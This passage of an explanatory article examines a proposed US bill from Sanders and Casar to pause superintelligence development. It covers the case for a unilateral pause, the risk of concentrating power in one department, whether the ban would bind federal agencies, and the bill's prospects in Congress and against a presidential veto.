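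Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He reportedly replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a fair defence of regulation, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China refuses to stop.

A better answer for the sponsors is that if American companies are the most likely to build a superintelligence first, pausing them delays the danger at least until somebody else catches up. ITIF therefore goes too far in claiming that the bill would do nothing to eliminate the risks. Trump told reporters and diplomats that week that the United States was leading China "by a lot"; a larger lead would mean the country could pause for longer before China caught up.

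### Power in one department

The bill would also give one department the power to decide which companies may build advanced AI. A president could use that power to punish a company that criticised the government or reward one that helped it. Large companies might persuade officials to write rules that only they could afford to follow, as the railways came to influence their regulator.

Sanders responds to concerns about power by saying that a few companies already have too much of it. He argues that the American people and people around the world must decide humanity's future, rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". An elected government is more accountable than a private company, but people abroad have no vote in American elections. PauseAI's veto for a coalition of countries would give them some influence, but the bill has no similar provision.

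The ban also may not cover the government's own projects. The sponsors' summary applies it to any "person or entity". American courts normally presume that "person" in a law does not include the federal government unless Congress makes clear that it does, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" might cover a military laboratory or an intelligence agency, but Congress could settle the matter by naming them. Otherwise, the government might be the only one legally allowed to build a superintelligence.

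### The bill after the November elections

The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar presented it on 23 September. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Congress where Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree even on milder rules. It has not become law, although Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters supported it in a Data for Progress poll.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but this gives the sponsors only limited help. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, on 3 January, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. They could define superintelligence more precisely in the new version. Democratic committee leaders could then give the bill a hearing. But many Democrats may prefer a weaker law, and opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

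Trump could veto the bill even if Congress passed it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes AI as a race that the United States must win. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate, so the sponsors would need many Republicans as well as their own allies. Some prominent conservatives share the sponsors' fears. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump who has no vote in Congress, signed the 2025 statement and attended a conference on AI with Sanders a week before the bill appeared.
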